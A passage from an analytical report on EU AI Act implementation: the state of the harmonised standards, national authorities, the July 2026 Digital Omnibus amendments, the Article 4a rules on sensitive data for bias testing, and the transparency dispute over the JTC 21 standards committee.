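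### The Vienna talk of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 Wazir spoke at a conference of the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. The German-language slides, *AI Act Readiness* (2026), are about whether authorities and companies are ready to apply the Act. The rules for high-risk systems were then due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

Wazir began with the standards, which she matched to the ten subjects of the Commission's request, from risk management to cybersecurity. She described their status as ranging from working draft to nearly final. A European standard normally goes from a working group to a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

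The most advanced draft, on quality management, had failed its public enquiry in January. Too few countries supported it, they represented too small a share of the population, and the draft drew 1,288 comments. It has since become the first of the requested standards to be published. European Parliament Research dates the publication to October 2026, although Portail Qualité already listed it as published in July.

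| Subject | Standard | February 2026 | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Draft had failed its first vote | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft with the Commission for review | German public enquiry ended 11 November |
| Transparency | prEN 18229 | Draft with the Commission for review | In development, now as a separate part |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Experts still revising it | In development |
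| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Experts still revising it | In development |
| Language-processing evaluation | ISO/IEC 23282 | Approved with comments | In development |

The experts on bias and datasets had hoped to send their drafts to the Commission by 15 June 2026. In late October, European Parliament Research still listed all the requested standards as in development, except the one on quality management.

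Wazir also saw problems with the authorities. Many member states had not yet named theirs, although the deadline was August 2025. The existing ones were a mix of sector, data protection and telecoms regulators, with little expertise in AI, few resources and little infrastructure. She listed three channels through which the authorities cooperate: an informal network, another network called NoLeFa, and a group under the EU's AI Board. The slide ended with "And Article 77?" Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to companies' documentation on high-risk AI systems.

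The EU's legislators broadly agreed with Wazir. The July 2026 amendments cite late standards and delays in setting up national supervision as reasons why complying with the Act had become harder than expected. They also clarify which bodies can use Article 77 and move some supervision to the Commission's AI Office, which now oversees most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group. This takes some technically demanding cases away from national authorities, but they generally still supervise recruitment software that a small company builds on somebody else's model, so Wazir's concern about their expertise still applies.

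Wazir said that many companies were waiting, but that consultants and toolmakers for responsible AI were multiplying, and testing and certification organisations were building up expertise on a large scale. She presented the Act as a chance to think differently about AI and make "Made in EU" stand for high-quality, responsible and environmentally conscious systems. The StandICT.eu profile similarly describes quality and fairness as a selling point for European AI.

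This is a hope, since neither document gives evidence that customers choose or pay more for such systems. Others see the Act mainly as a burden. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises it for overregulating and demanding too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels merely bought itself time.

### The Digital Omnibus

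The Digital Omnibus was still a proposal when Wazir spoke. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to begin only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. That would have left companies unsure when to be ready. The first point on Wazir's slide was to set concrete dates.

The final law, dated 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July, moves the start date of the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, and of those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The dates no longer depend on the standards, so companies can plan, but they may have little time to apply a standard that arrives late. The 16-month delay for recruitment software also rewards the companies that waited.

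The slide also listed two proposed articles for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one on using data to train AI and one on treating AI output as personal data. The July law does not amend the GDPR, so it left both unsettled, but it did settle Wazir's remaining point, about sensitive data for bias testing.

### Why bias tests can require sensitive data

To compare how a system treats two groups, a tester must know who belongs to each. Suppose hiring software assesses 200 qualified applicants, 160 from the ethnic majority and 40 from a minority. It rejects 24 (15%) of the majority applicants and 14 (35%) of the minority applicants. If the records do not include ethnic origin, the tester sees only that the software rejected 38 of 200 people, or 19%, and cannot detect the difference. The rejection rates can differ even if the software does not use ethnic origin, because details such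 as an applicant's address or school can be related to it.

FRA ran into this problem in its analysis of dialect, because it had no data on the authors' ethnic origin.

The GDPR generally prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, with some exceptions. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can compare men and women without a special exception. The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data against bias. The new Article 4a extends this to their deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the bias could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, which reproduces the text, the company must

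- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- limit reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, and control who sees them;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why it needed them.

The EU's data protection bodies had asked for strict limits of this kind in January 2026, the National Law Review reported. The permission already applies, so companies can test their systems before the high-risk rules begin.

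Some bias tests will not qualify, because they do not need personal data. The FRA team, for example, found large differences between religions using template sentences, without anybody's records. The hiring test concerns what happens to real applicants, but Article 4a only permits the use of data. An employer that has never asked applicants about their ethnic origin still has no data to test with, and applicants may not want to answer.

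The conditions could also hinder the testing that Wazir recommends. Her method tests a system at several stages, but a company that deletes the data after correcting a bias may have to collect them again for the next test. The ban on access by other parties may make it harder to hire an outside tester.

### Complaints about JTC 21

In the podcast, Wazir was hopeful that the standards would form a good framework and improve over time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU policy, is much more critical of how JTC 21 writes them. On 16 July 2025, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September, according to *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025).

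The group bases its complaint on court rulings that treat harmonised standards as part of EU law. It argues that the public should therefore know who writes them. It wants JTC 21 to publish its minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and consultants to name the clients they represent. It also says a few large companies dominate the work.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes do not have to be public. It said releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission considered industry's central role reasonable because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users. It added that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and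 that the EU funds consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business groups to take part in standardisation.

On industry dominance, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible people answered and warns that they may not be representative. If just over half of those 146 came from outside industry and the 49 who did not answer all worked for companies, the share from outside industry would be about 38%. A headcount also does not measure who writes the text or has time to attend every meeting. The Commission could not check the figures against a membership list, because the list does not show the experts' employers.

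The attempt to speed up the work made openness a more pressing issue. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the final formal vote if its public enquiry succeeds, in which case comments from the enquiry must wait for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The failed vote on quality management partly supports their case, since it shows that national bodies can stop a draft they dislike. But an objection that does not stop a draft may not change the first version that companies use.

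The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting by 16 June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies.

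Wazir doesn't mention the dispute in either of her slide decks. Her affiliation and the fellowship that supported her work on bias are public, so outsiders can see that she helps write standards and also runs a company that helps clients meet them. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the same information about every expert. Its demands resemble the questions Wazir wants developers to answer about a dataset, such as who produced it, why, and who paid for it.
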